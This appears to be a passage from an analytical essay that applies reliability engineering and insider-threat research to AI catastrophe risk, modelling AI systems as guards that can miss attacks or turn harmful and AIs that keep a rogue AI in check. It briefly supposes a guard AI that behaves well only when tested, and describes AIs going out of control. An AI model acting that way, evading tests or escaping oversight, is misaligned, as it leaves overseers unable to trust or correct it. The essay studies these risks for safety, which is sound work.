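The urn argument depends on attack being easier than defence. The commenter argued that it is, because people die easily, extorting a few of them might be enough to take control, and biotechnology seems to favour attackers by more than 1 to 1, though maybe not by 1,000 to 1.

A simple model turns such a ratio into a value of k. Suppose that all the systems are equally powerful and that it takes g sound systems to contain one harmful system. If i of the n systems are harmful, the defence needs gi sound systems and has n − i. It fails when gi is greater than n − i, which is the same as

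$$i > \frac{n}{1+g}.$$

The threshold k is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. For 100 systems it takes these values.

| Sound systems needed to contain one harmful system (g) | Threshold (k) for n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (series) |
| 9 | 11 |
| 1 | 51 (majority) |
| 1/9 | 91 |
| 1/100 | 100 (parallel) |

Series and parallel structures are thus the two ends of a scale from easy attack to easy defence. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, any population of up to 1,000 systems is a series structure, but in a population of a million it takes 1,000 harmful systems to cause a catastrophe. k is close to a fixed share of the population, 1/(1 + g), so a very large population of independent systems is safe only if q is below that share, or about 0.1 percent at 1,000 to 1.

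This assumes that sound systems can be added to the defence and that they help. If no number of them could contain a released pathogen, k would stay at 1 however large the population grew, and each new system would only add risk. The ratio also depends on how much effort each side is willing to make. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models an attacker and a defender when the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's relative costs are lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

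### Weakest link and best shot

The terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" come from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, as flood defences do. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people try for one prize of overwhelming importance to the community.

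If each contribution is either 0 or 1, the minimum is the structure function of a series system and the maximum is that of a parallel system. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats the minimum and maximum as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods.

Hirshleifer was mainly interested in incentives, which the reliability formulas leave out. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who slacks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, while under the best-shot rule each person can hope that someone else will make the effort. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in the public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments. If AI developers behave the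 same way, q depends on the structure. A parallel structure has the lowest risk for a given q, but it gives each developer the strongest reason to leave safety to the others.

Varian's economic version of the weakest link also differs from the series formula in how group size affects reliability. In his model, reliability depends only on the smallest effort, so adding identical contributors leaves it unchanged. Reliability falls as the group grows only if the contributors differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very costly. In the series formula, adding components raises the risk of failure even when they are identical, because each has its own separate chance of failing.

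In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the terms to different parts of safety work rather than to AI as a whole. They treat basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any country could endanger all of them, much as a disease can spread across borders. Shared standards for assessing safety need combined effort from many parties. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how software behaves, would be a best shot, since everyone could adopt it once somebody had found it. Such a breakthrough would lower q for many systems at once, which is different from one sound AI system stopping the harmful ones.

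### A fault tree for a mixed structure

Varian says many systems mix these cases, and a realistic AI catastrophe probably would too. Engineers describe such mixtures with fault trees, which H. A. Watson developed at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them are necessary.

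Suppose there are three AI systems, A, B and C, and an emergency shutdown procedure that people operate. Any one harmful system causes a catastrophe if the shutdown fails. If all three are harmful, they cause a catastrophe even if the shutdown works.

```
Catastrophe (OR)
├── Uncontained system (AND)
│   ├── S: the shutdown fails
│   └── At least one harmful system (OR)
│       ├── A turns harmful
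│       ├── B turns harmful
│       └── C turns harmful
└── No sound system left (AND)
    ├── A turns harmful
    ├── B turns harmful
    └── C turns harmful
```

A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has four minimal cut sets: {S, A}, {S, B}, {S, C} and {A, B, C}. The combination {S, A, B} also causes a catastrophe, but it isn't minimal, because S and A are enough without B. A series system of n components has n minimal cut sets with one member each, and a parallel system has one minimal cut set with n members.

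Let each AI system turn harmful with probability q and the shutdown fail with probability s, all independently. The two main branches share A, B and C, so treating them as independent would give a slightly wrong answer. It is easier to consider the shutdown first. If it fails, one harmful system is enough, and if it works, it takes all three:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = s\,[1-(1-q)^3] + (1-s)\,q^3.$$

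With q = 0.1 and s = 0.05, this is 0.05 × 0.271 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 1.45 percent. Adding the probabilities of the four minimal cut sets gives 1.6 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts some outcomes more than once. This shortcut is popular because its error is small when failures are rare.

Adding a fourth system of the same kind, so that the lower branch requires all four to turn harmful, raises the risk to 1.73 percent. The fourth system makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, and this outweighs the drop in the chance that all are. If the shutdown failed only once in 1,000 times, the fourth system would instead lower the risk from 0.13 to 0.04 percent. It would leave the risk unchanged if the shutdown failed about 1.2 percent of the time. As more systems are added, however, the lower branch becomes negligible and the risk climbs towards s, the probability that the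 shutdown fails.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

AND and OR gates also appear in a broader dispute about AI risk, where the inputs are claims about the world instead of individual AI systems. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two examples. In Joseph Carlsmith's conjunctive model (an AND gate), existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI requires six conditions to all hold, so the total probability can't exceed that of any single condition. In Nate Soares's disjunctive model (an OR gate), any one of a set of conditions could cause a catastrophe from AGI, so the total probability can't be lower than that of any single condition.

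The risk can depend heavily on the structure. If a catastrophe requires six conditions and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. If any one of six independent conditions is enough and each has a 20 percent chance, safety requires avoiding all six, so the risk is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent.

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that most models of AI catastrophe are conjunctive, so uncertainty about the individual steps makes worlds with very low risk more common than a central estimate suggests. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent, independently of the others. The average risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, but the median is only 0.07 percent, and about one world in nine has a risk above the average. Bates takes this as grounds for optimism, but acknowledges the pessimist's reply that where the risk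 isn't low, it is likely to be very high. The average is 1.6 percent on either reading. In a disjunctive model, the same uncertainty would make very high risk the usual case.

Carlsmith's and Soares's models can fit together in one tree. Sienicki and Sienicki describe several pathways to catastrophe, including misaligned AI, human misuse, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy. Each pathway needs its own series of steps and failed safeguards (a conjunctive structure), but any one pathway might be enough (a disjunctive structure). They warn against multiplying all the risk factors together, because a zero for any one would make the total zero. A person could still misuse an AI with almost no autonomy, for example, even though the lack of autonomy rules out some other pathways. The pathways also overlap and influence one another, so their probabilities can't be combined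 as if they were independent.

A conjunctive model does not by itself specify how many AI systems have to turn harmful. One of its six conditions might be that at least one system does, which is a series structure inside an AND gate. Adding systems would push the probability of that condition towards 1 without changing the probabilities of the other five. If each of those five had a probability of 80 percent, the total risk would level off at about 33 percent.

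## AI systems as guards that can also turn harmful

An AI system assigned to stop harmful ones can fail by missing an attack or by turning harmful itself. A second guard helps if the first one misses something, but it is also one more system that could turn harmful. Earlier, an AI system that produced nothing counted as working, because it did no harm. For a guard, doing nothing is a failure too, so the model needs three states for each guard (working, failing to act, and harmful) instead of two.

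### Relays that stick open or closed

Engineers met the same problem in relays, which can stick open and carry no current when they should, or stick closed and carry current when they shouldn't. Two relays in parallel still carry current if one sticks open, but either can keep the circuit on by sticking closed. Two in series can still cut the current if one sticks closed, but either can break the circuit by sticking open.

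According to Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976), Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found the best number of redundant units when units can fail in two ways. Ben-Dov (1980), in *Optimal Reliability Design of K-out-of-N Systems Subject to Two Kinds of Failure*, extended the problem to k-out-of-n systems. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) models a system that works if fewer than k components fail closed and fewer than n − k + 1 fail open, such as a circuit that carries current whenever at least k of its relays are closed. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is the best design. It covers juries as well as relays, since a jury can convict the innocent or acquit the guilty.

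A guard that misses an attack is like a relay stuck open, and a guard that turns harmful is like one stuck closed. At k = 1, the circuit fails if any relay sticks closed or if all of them stick open. In the simplest model of guards, the system likewise fails if any guard turns harmful or if all of them miss the attack.

### The best number of guards

Suppose that, in a given year, each guard is independently idle with probability a, turned (harmful) with probability b, and working otherwise, where b equals the q used earlier for AI systems in general. Suppose also that an attack from outside is certain. One working guard can stop any such attack, but one turned guard can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do.

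A catastrophe then happens in two cases. At least one guard has turned, which has probability $1-(1-b)^n$, or all of them are idle, which has probability $a^n$. Both can't happen at once, so

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1-(1-b)^n + a^n.$$

The first part is the series formula and the second is the parallel formula. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.001, the risk falls at first and then rises.

| Guards (n) | At least one has turned | All are idle | Total risk |
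|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.001% | 0.50% |

Three guards are best. Adding one guard to n others lowers the chance that all are idle by $a^n(1-a)$ and raises the chance that at least one has turned by $b(1-b)^n$. The addition is worthwhile as long as the first amount is larger, which means

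$$n < \frac{\ln\big((1-a)/b\big)}{\ln\big((1-b)/a\big)}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 2.96, so adding a guard helps if there are already one or two but not if there are three. The best number of guards isn't very sensitive to b. With a = 0.1, it is two if b is 1 percent and four if b is 0.01 percent, so making each guard ten times less likely to turn harmful justifies adding only about one more.

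Aircraft engines can fail in the same two ways, by stopping or by exploding and destroying the aircraft. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion. That makes a = 0.09 and b = 0.01, and the formula gives a risk of losing the aircraft of 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Real engines are far more reliable, but Downer reports that Boeing likewise argued that having two engines made its 777 safer, because there was less risk of one failing catastrophically.

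### When an attack is unlikely

Assuming that an attack is certain can overstate how useful guards are. A guard that turns harmful is dangerous with or without an attack, but idle guards matter only if an attack comes. If that happens with probability d, the risk is $1-(1-b)^n + d\,a^n$.

| Chance of an attack (d) | No guards | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10.1% | 1.2% | **0.40%** |
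| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | **0.30%** | 0.31% |
| 1% | 1% | **0.20%** | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | **0.10%** | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

In the last row, the safest choice is to have no guards. The first guard is worth having only if b is less than d(1 − a), that is, if it is less likely to turn harmful than to meet and stop an attack. *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah, 1990) gives a formula for the best k that includes a similar probability and the costs of the two kinds of failure.

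### Requiring two turned guards

So far, one turned guard has been enough for a catastrophe. Suppose it now takes two, while one working guard can still stop an attack. The first part of the formula becomes the chance that at least two guards have turned. The second part grows slightly, because the defence also fails if one guard has turned and all the rest are idle:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1-(1-b)^n - nb(1-b)^{n-1} + a^n + nba^{n-1}.$$

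With a = 0.1, b = 0.001 and an attack certain, the results are as follows.

| Guards (n) | Risk if one turned guard is enough | Risk if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.41% | 0.011% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.0020% |
| 6 | 0.60% | 0.0016% |
| 7 | 0.70% | 0.0021% |

The best number of guards rises from three to six, and the lowest risk falls from 0.40 to 0.0016 percent, a factor of about 250. The higher threshold alone accounts for only a factor of four, as the row for three guards shows. The rest comes from adding three guards, which would have increased the risk under the old threshold.

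Organisations can raise k with a two-person rule, which requires two people to be present for any task in which one person alone could cause a disaster. Bunn notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that such a rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. In the model, if it takes three turned guards to cause a disaster, the best number of guards is eight and the risk falls to about 1 in 15 million.

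The benefit is smaller if the rule also slows the defence. If two guards must also agree before either can stop an attack, the best number of guards is seven and the risk is 0.0028 percent. This case is closer to the relay circuit, where raising k makes it harder to switch the current on, whether or not it should be on.

The rule also needs a mechanism to enforce it by blocking any guard that acts alone. Downer points out that the devices that manage backup parts are often single points of failure, because backing them up would require another device to manage the backups. Suppose the enforcement mechanism has a 1 percent chance of being broken, and that when it is broken, one guard that turns harmful is again enough to cause harm. With six guards, the risk rises from 0.0016 to 0.0076 percent, and most of that comes from the chance that the mechanism is broken.

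### Where the low numbers come from

The result depends mostly on the assumption that guards are idle independently of one another. The chance that all six guards are idle is one in a million only because the model multiplies six separate chances of one in ten. If 1% of the cases in which a guard is idle had a cause that affected all six, such as a type of attack that none could recognise, the chance that all are idle would be at least one in a thousand. That alone would make the risk about 60 times higher.

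The estimated chance that two guards turn depends just as heavily on the assumption that they turn independently. With six independent guards and b = 0.001, only about 1 in 400 of the years with any turned guard would have two or more. Human insiders act together much more often. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 percent of insider crimes. The database covers many kinds of facilities and insiders, so the comparison is rough, but a 40-fold gap is hard to explain by that alone.

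They also describe a 2004 robbery of a bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, blackmailed both into helping, and took £26 million. Neither manager had been dishonest beforehand, and they did not turn independently, because the thieves needed both and targeted both. An attacker who knows the threshold can target exactly that number of guards.

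The model also assumes that one working guard is enough. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan, one reason was that a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. If stopping an attack takes two working guards, and one turned guard is still enough for catastrophe, the best number of guards rises from three to five and the risk rises from 0.40 to 0.54 percent.

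### Why more nuclear guards might mean less security

Finally, the model keeps a and b the same however many guards there are. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this after September 11, 2001, when the United States was rushing to add guards at its nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

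The first was that one more guard could cause all the others to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration, in which 40 percent of engine failures destroy every other engine. When failures are rare, the guard formula puts the risk with two engines at about four-fifths of the risk with one, and the risk with three at about six-fifths. For guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of guarded non-nuclear facilities in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

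The second reason was shirking. People who know that others are on duty may make less effort, which raises *a* as *n* grows. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this helps explain why more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft missed switches that were apparently installed upside down. That is a guess, because nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have done better. A short formal model, *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that shirking can make a larger team less reliable even when extra members cost nothing.

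The third was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan blamed it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported postponing the launch because cold weather might stiffen a rubber seal, then changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it. The cold disabled both seals. The example is disputed because other accounts emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk.

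### Bunn's reply

Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added more ways this could do harm. Guards who work longer hours get tired, and employers who hire in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully. But he thought the argument showed only that the number of guards needs careful thought, because adding guards can also help. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight.

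A larger force can also raise the threshold. In an example from Bunn, five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, which leaves four against four. With 20 guards, one traitor leaves 19 against four. Extra guards help in a gunfight, where the traitor adds only one person to the other side, but not if the traitor could do the damage alone. For that case Bunn proposed the two-person rule, which a small force might not have enough people to apply.

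Bunn also showed that the argument about shirking depends heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, which reaches zero at six guards. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each added guard. If one effective guard is enough and the guards act independently, the whole force has the following chance of success.

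| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Bunn found multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect a force to become useless at six guards. That is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that managers add guards without thinking about these effects. Under multiplication, success also becomes very unlikely eventually. At 0.85, a force of 30 guards succeeds only 18 percent of the time. The important comparison is between where the peak lies and the number of guards in service, and Bunn stressed that no public data could settle this. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear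 sites already staged with laser-tag weapons.

### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Because there was so little data, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. An earlier version of the paper gives the equations. The simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed, and administrators keep hiring as long as they see a gap in security. If nothing else changes, they close the gap.

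Infiltration made the policy backfire. Security rose at first but fell before reaching the target, and it kept falling as administrators responded by hiring more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without causing a collapse, but it made infiltration worse because less effective guards led to more hiring. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a collapse either, but it led administrators to take on more risky facilities until security was only just adequate, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

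These results depend heavily on the inputs. Managers in the simulation can properly supervise only ten guards. The chance that a guard is an infiltrator rises 20-fold, from 0.05 percent with ten guards to 1 percent with twelve, and infiltrators greatly strengthen the attackers. No measurements support those numbers, and a gentler rise might not have produced a collapse. For shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent, and noted that the result holds only if effectiveness levels off above zero. In Sagan's illustration it does not level off above zero, which explains why the two disagree.

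The remedy in the simulation was to expand supervision along with the guard force. The guard formula shows why this matters even without a sudden jump. If a fixed amount of supervision is shared among the guards, so that b rises from 0.1 percent with one guard to 0.2 percent with two and 0.3 percent with three, three guards are still best, but the risk is 1.0 percent instead of 0.40 percent.

### From human guards to AI guards

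Some of these problems are specific to human guards. AI guards don't get tired from longer hours, and a developer that needs ten more can run ten more copies without lowering its standards. One round of vetting covers every copy, so a and b needn't rise with n. But copies share their faults, so the low risks in the tables don't apply to them. Using different models as guards might make them more independent, but the developer has to vet each model separately, and some will be worse than others.

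Shirking may or may not carry over to AI guards. Sagan distinguished machine parts, which are unaware of one another, from people, who know that they have backup. An AI guard could be in either position, depending on what information it gets. Developers could measure the effect by testing a guard on the same attacks with and without telling it that other guards are watching.

Overcompensation applies fully to AI guards, because it concerns the people who decide what to deploy. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent, and the developer adds one guard that lowers the risk to 0.2 percent. If the developer then feels safe enough to run more dangerous systems, which raises the chance of an attack to 9 percent, the risk returns to 1 percent.

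Data on idleness should be easier to get for AI guards than it was for nuclear guards, since developers can cheaply stage thousands of mock attacks. The results would hold only for attackers similar in ability to the mock ones. Bunn made the same point about human guards, who may be very effective against three attackers but hopeless against ten.

The chance of turning, b, is much harder to measure. By the earlier 3/q estimate, confirming that b is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials, and if b is a yearly probability, each trial has to represent a year of service. A guard that behaves well only when tested would pass every trial. Not knowing b matters less for choosing the number of guards than for estimating the risk. If a developer picks three guards and b turns out to be 1 percent, the risk is 3.1 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the best number of guards. If b turns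 out to be 0.01 percent, the risk is 0.13 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for the best number.

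## When the systems are not identical

The formulas so far assume that every AI system has the same q and counts equally towards the threshold. Neither assumption is likely to be true of real systems, because developers differ in how carefully they train and test, and a system that runs a power grid can do more damage than one that sorts photographs. The formulas can work without either assumption as long as the systems remain independent.

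### Counting failures when each q is different

If system $j$ fails with probability $q_j$, the chance that exactly $i$ of the $n$ systems fail is

$$P(\text{exactly } i \text{ fail}) = \sum_{|A| = i} \; \prod_{j \in A} q_j \prod_{j \notin A} (1 - q_j),$$

where the sum runs over every set $A$ of $i$ systems. This is the Poisson binomial distribution, which Tang and Tang (2019) survey in *The Poisson binomial distribution*. Adding up the terms one by one soon becomes hopeless, because there are about 10²⁹ ways for exactly 50 of 100 systems to fail.

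A short recursion avoids this by bringing in one system at a time. Let $P_m(i)$ be the chance that exactly $i$ of the first $m$ systems fail. Pivotal decomposition, with system $m$ as the chosen component, gives

$$P_m(i) = q_m P_{m-1}(i-1) + (1 - q_m) P_{m-1}(i),$$

starting from $P_0(0) = 1$. Huseby and Dahl get the same numbers by multiplying polynomials, and show that the work grows roughly as n². For 100 systems it takes about 15,000 multiplications and additions.

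With three systems whose failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it can be done by hand.

| Systems included | None fail | 1 fails | 2 fail | 3 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first (q = 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| first two (adding q = 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | |
| all three (adding q = 0.3) | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.092 | 0.006 |

The 0.398, for example, is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.26. The risk is therefore 49.6 percent if one failure is enough, 9.8 percent if it takes two and 0.6 percent if it takes all three. Three identical systems with the same average, 0.2, would give 48.8, 10.4 and 0.8 percent. The differences among the systems slightly raise the risk for the series structure and slightly lower it for the other two.

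### The effect of spread

Looking at two systems at a time shows why. Suppose their failure probabilities are m + d and m − d. Both fail with probability (m + d)(m − d), or m² − d². At least one fails with probability 2m − m² + d², which is the sum of their failure probabilities minus the probability that both fail. Moving the two probabilities further apart without changing their average increases d, which raises the probability that at least one system fails and lowers the probability that both fail by the same amount.

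In a series structure, a pair of systems affects the outcome only if none of the others fails, and then one failure in the pair is enough to make the whole structure fail. Making the pair's failure probabilities more unequal, while keeping their average fixed, therefore raises the risk. In a parallel structure, the pair affects the outcome only if all the others fail, and then both must fail too, so the same change lowers the risk.

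This extends to any number of systems. In an unequal population, we can take one system above the average and one below it, and move their probabilities towards each other by equal amounts until one reaches the average. Each step lowers the series risk and raises the parallel risk (or leaves it at zero), and after at most n − 1 steps every system has the average q. For a given average, identical systems therefore have the lowest possible series risk and the highest possible parallel risk.

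For a threshold in between, the pair matters in two situations. If exactly k − 1 of the other systems fail, one more failure is enough, and spread adds d² to the chance of getting it. If exactly k − 2 fail, both members of the pair have to fail, and spread takes d² away. Compared with a pair that both have probability m, the risk changes by

$$d^2 \left[ P(\text{exactly } k-1 \text{ of the others fail}) - P(\text{exactly } k-2 \text{ of the others fail}) \right].$$

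When failures are rare and k is at least 2, the second probability is normally the larger one, so spread lowers the risk.

Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved a general result comparing unequal populations of independent systems with identical ones. Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems*, restate it for a threshold of k. If the expected number of failures is k or more, an unequal population is at least as likely to reach k failures as an identical one with the same average failure probability. If the expected number is k − 1 or less, the unequal population is at most as likely to reach k failures. Between k − 1 and k, either population may be more likely to do so.

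Now take ten systems, nine with q = 0.001 and one with q = 0.2. The average is 0.0209.

| Failures needed (k) | Risk with the actual mix | Risk if all ten had the average q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (series) | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.0007% | 0.098% |
| 10 (parallel) | 2 in 10²⁸ | 1.6 in 10¹⁷ |

Assuming that every system has the average failure probability gives an error of less than 10% for the series structure. The same assumption overstates the risk almost tenfold at k = 2 and more than 100-fold at k = 3, because one bad system cannot reach the threshold of k failures unless good systems also fail.

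This works only if the actual mix is fixed. If each of the ten systems instead had an independent 10 percent chance of being a bad one with q = 0.2, and otherwise had q = 0.001, each would fail with probability 0.0209. The right-hand column would then be exactly correct, since some populations would contain no bad system and others two or three. The figures in the middle column are low because we know that only one system is bad.

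A single q won't understate the risk if it is chosen to give the correct series risk. Here that q is 2.3 percent, slightly above the average. A theorem reported by Tang and Tang implies that ten identical systems with this q are at least as dangerous as the actual mix at every threshold.

### Which system to improve

If developers or regulators can make only one system safer, which one to choose depends on the structure. The usual measure is *Birnbaum importance*, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. It is the rate at which the total risk changes as one component's q changes and the others stay the same.

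By pivotal decomposition, the total risk is a straight line in $q_i$, and its slope is the importance:

$$B_i = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid i \text{ fails}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid i \text{ is sound}).$$

As Rausand explains in *Component Importance*, this is also the probability that component $i$ is critical, meaning that the outcome depends on it. In a k-out-of-n structure, a component is critical when exactly k − 1 of the others fail. A system's importance therefore doesn't depend on its own q.

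In a series structure, a system is critical if all the others are working, and in a parallel structure if all the others have failed. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021) calculate both cases for three components in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*.

| Component's failure probability | Importance in series | Importance in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.0004 |
| 0.04 | 0.941 | 0.0005 |
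| 0.01 | 0.912 | 0.0020 |

The most important component is the least reliable one in a series system and the most reliable one in a parallel system. For example, if three independent components in parallel have failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, all three fail with probability 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 1 in 50,000. Reducing the 0.01 to 0.005 halves this probability, while reducing the 0.05 by the same amount, to 0.045, lowers it by only a tenth.

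That comparison favours the best component because half a point is half of its failure probability, a cut that may be very hard to make. In a parallel structure, halving any one component's q halves the risk, so the sensible choice is the component whose q is easiest to halve. Rausand gives a second measure, the improvement potential, which is the fall in risk if a component became perfect. It equals $q_i B_i$, and in a parallel structure it is the same for every component. In a series structure, both measures are highest for the worst component.

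The ten AI systems show how much the choice of measure can matter. In series, the bad system has an importance of 0.99 and each good one 0.79. These values are close, but the bad system's q can fall by up to 20 percentage points, and each good one's by only 0.1. Halving the bad system's q cuts the risk from 20.7 to 10.8 percent, while halving the q of all nine good systems cuts it only to 20.4 percent.

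If catastrophe requires two failures, the order of importance reverses. The bad system's importance falls to 0.009, because its failure matters only when exactly one of the nine good systems also fails. Each good system's importance is 0.20, because the bad system fails in a fifth of all years and one more failure is then enough. But halving the bad system's q still cuts the risk from 0.18 to 0.09 percent. A regulator would have to halve the q of all nine good systems to get the same reduction. Improving the bad system first is therefore still better unless halving its q costs more than nine times as much as halving a good system's.

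Rausand also suggests using importance to decide where better data are worth the effort. In the series case, if the bad system's true q were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the risk would be almost 10 percentage points higher. If a good system's q were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the risk would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Systems of unequal weight

AI systems may also differ in how much damage they can do. *An Algorithm for Computing the Reliability of Weighted-k-out-of-n Systems* (Wu and Chen, 1994) gives each component a positive whole-number weight. In the version that counts failures, the structure fails when the total weight of the failed components reaches k. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary k-out-of-n structure. For AI, the weight could stand for a system's capability, the number of people who rely on it or the machinery it controls.

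Their recursion is like the one above, except that a failure now uses up part of the threshold. Let $R(i, j)$ be the chance that the first $i$ components produce a failed weight of at least $j$. If component $i$ has weight $w_i$, then

$$R(i, j) = q_i R(i-1,\, j - w_i) + (1 - q_i) R(i-1,\, j),$$

and $R$ is 1 whenever $j$ is zero or less.

Wu and Chen work through an example with component weights of 2, 6 and 4, in which the system fails when the total weight of failed components reaches 5. The component of weight 6 can cause this alone, while the other two must fail together. If each component fails independently with probability 0.1, the risk of system failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9 percent. If the weights were equal and any two failures were needed, the risk would be 2.8 percent. The equal-weight system tolerates any single failure, but the unequal weights make it a series system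 of two parts, the heavy component and the parallel pair formed by the other two.

The same thing can happen in a large population. With 1,000 equal systems, q = 0.1 and a threshold of 20 percent, the risk was about 3 in 10²¹. Suppose one of the 1,000 now holds a quarter of the total weight, and catastrophe occurs when systems with 20 percent of the weight turn harmful. That system can cause catastrophe by itself, so the risk is 10 percent, and the other 999 add almost nothing to it. Adding more small systems helps only if they bring the large one's share below the threshold.

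Even that may not be enough, because a system can be dominant without reaching the threshold alone. About a tenth of the remaining weight fails in any case. A system with 15 percent of the weight would, if it failed, bring the expected total to 15 + 8.5, or 23.5 percent, and the risk would again be about 10 percent. In general, when the rest of the population is large and evenly divided, a system with a share $w$ decides the outcome if $w + q(1 - w)$ is above the threshold $f$, which means

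$$w > \frac{f - q}{1 - q}.$$

With f = 0.2 and q = 0.1, this is 11 percent. Having many systems therefore stops protecting against catastrophe well before any one system is large enough to cause one alone.

### AIs that keep one another in check

A weighted structure still needs a threshold. The essay *"Redundant" AI alignment* derives one from a contest between one rogue AI and all the others. It supposes that someone has built a superhuman AI and knows how to align it with any given person's wishes. It proposes running many of these AIs for different people, so that if one gets out of control, the others can shut it down.

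The model has n AIs. Each has a capability X, drawn independently from the same distribution, and each tries to go out of control with a probability that corresponds to q. The others stop it if their pooled capability, C, exceeds its own. A catastrophe occurs if at least one AI tries to go out of control and is not stopped.

The risk then depends on how the AIs' capabilities combine. In the first case, the AIs can't cooperate, and C is the capability of the strongest one trying to stop the rogue. Only the most capable AI can then escape, so the risk is the probability that it turns rogue. If that probability, q, is the same for every AI, the risk is q however many AIs there are. If more capable AIs are more likely to turn rogue, adding AIs raises the risk, because the strongest AI in a larger group tends to be more capable.

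In the second case, cooperation is perfect and C is the sum of the others' capabilities, so a rogue has to be stronger than all the others combined. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that one of the AIs is that strong is 1/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 24 for five AIs and 1 in 362,880 for ten. The risk is this chance multiplied by q.

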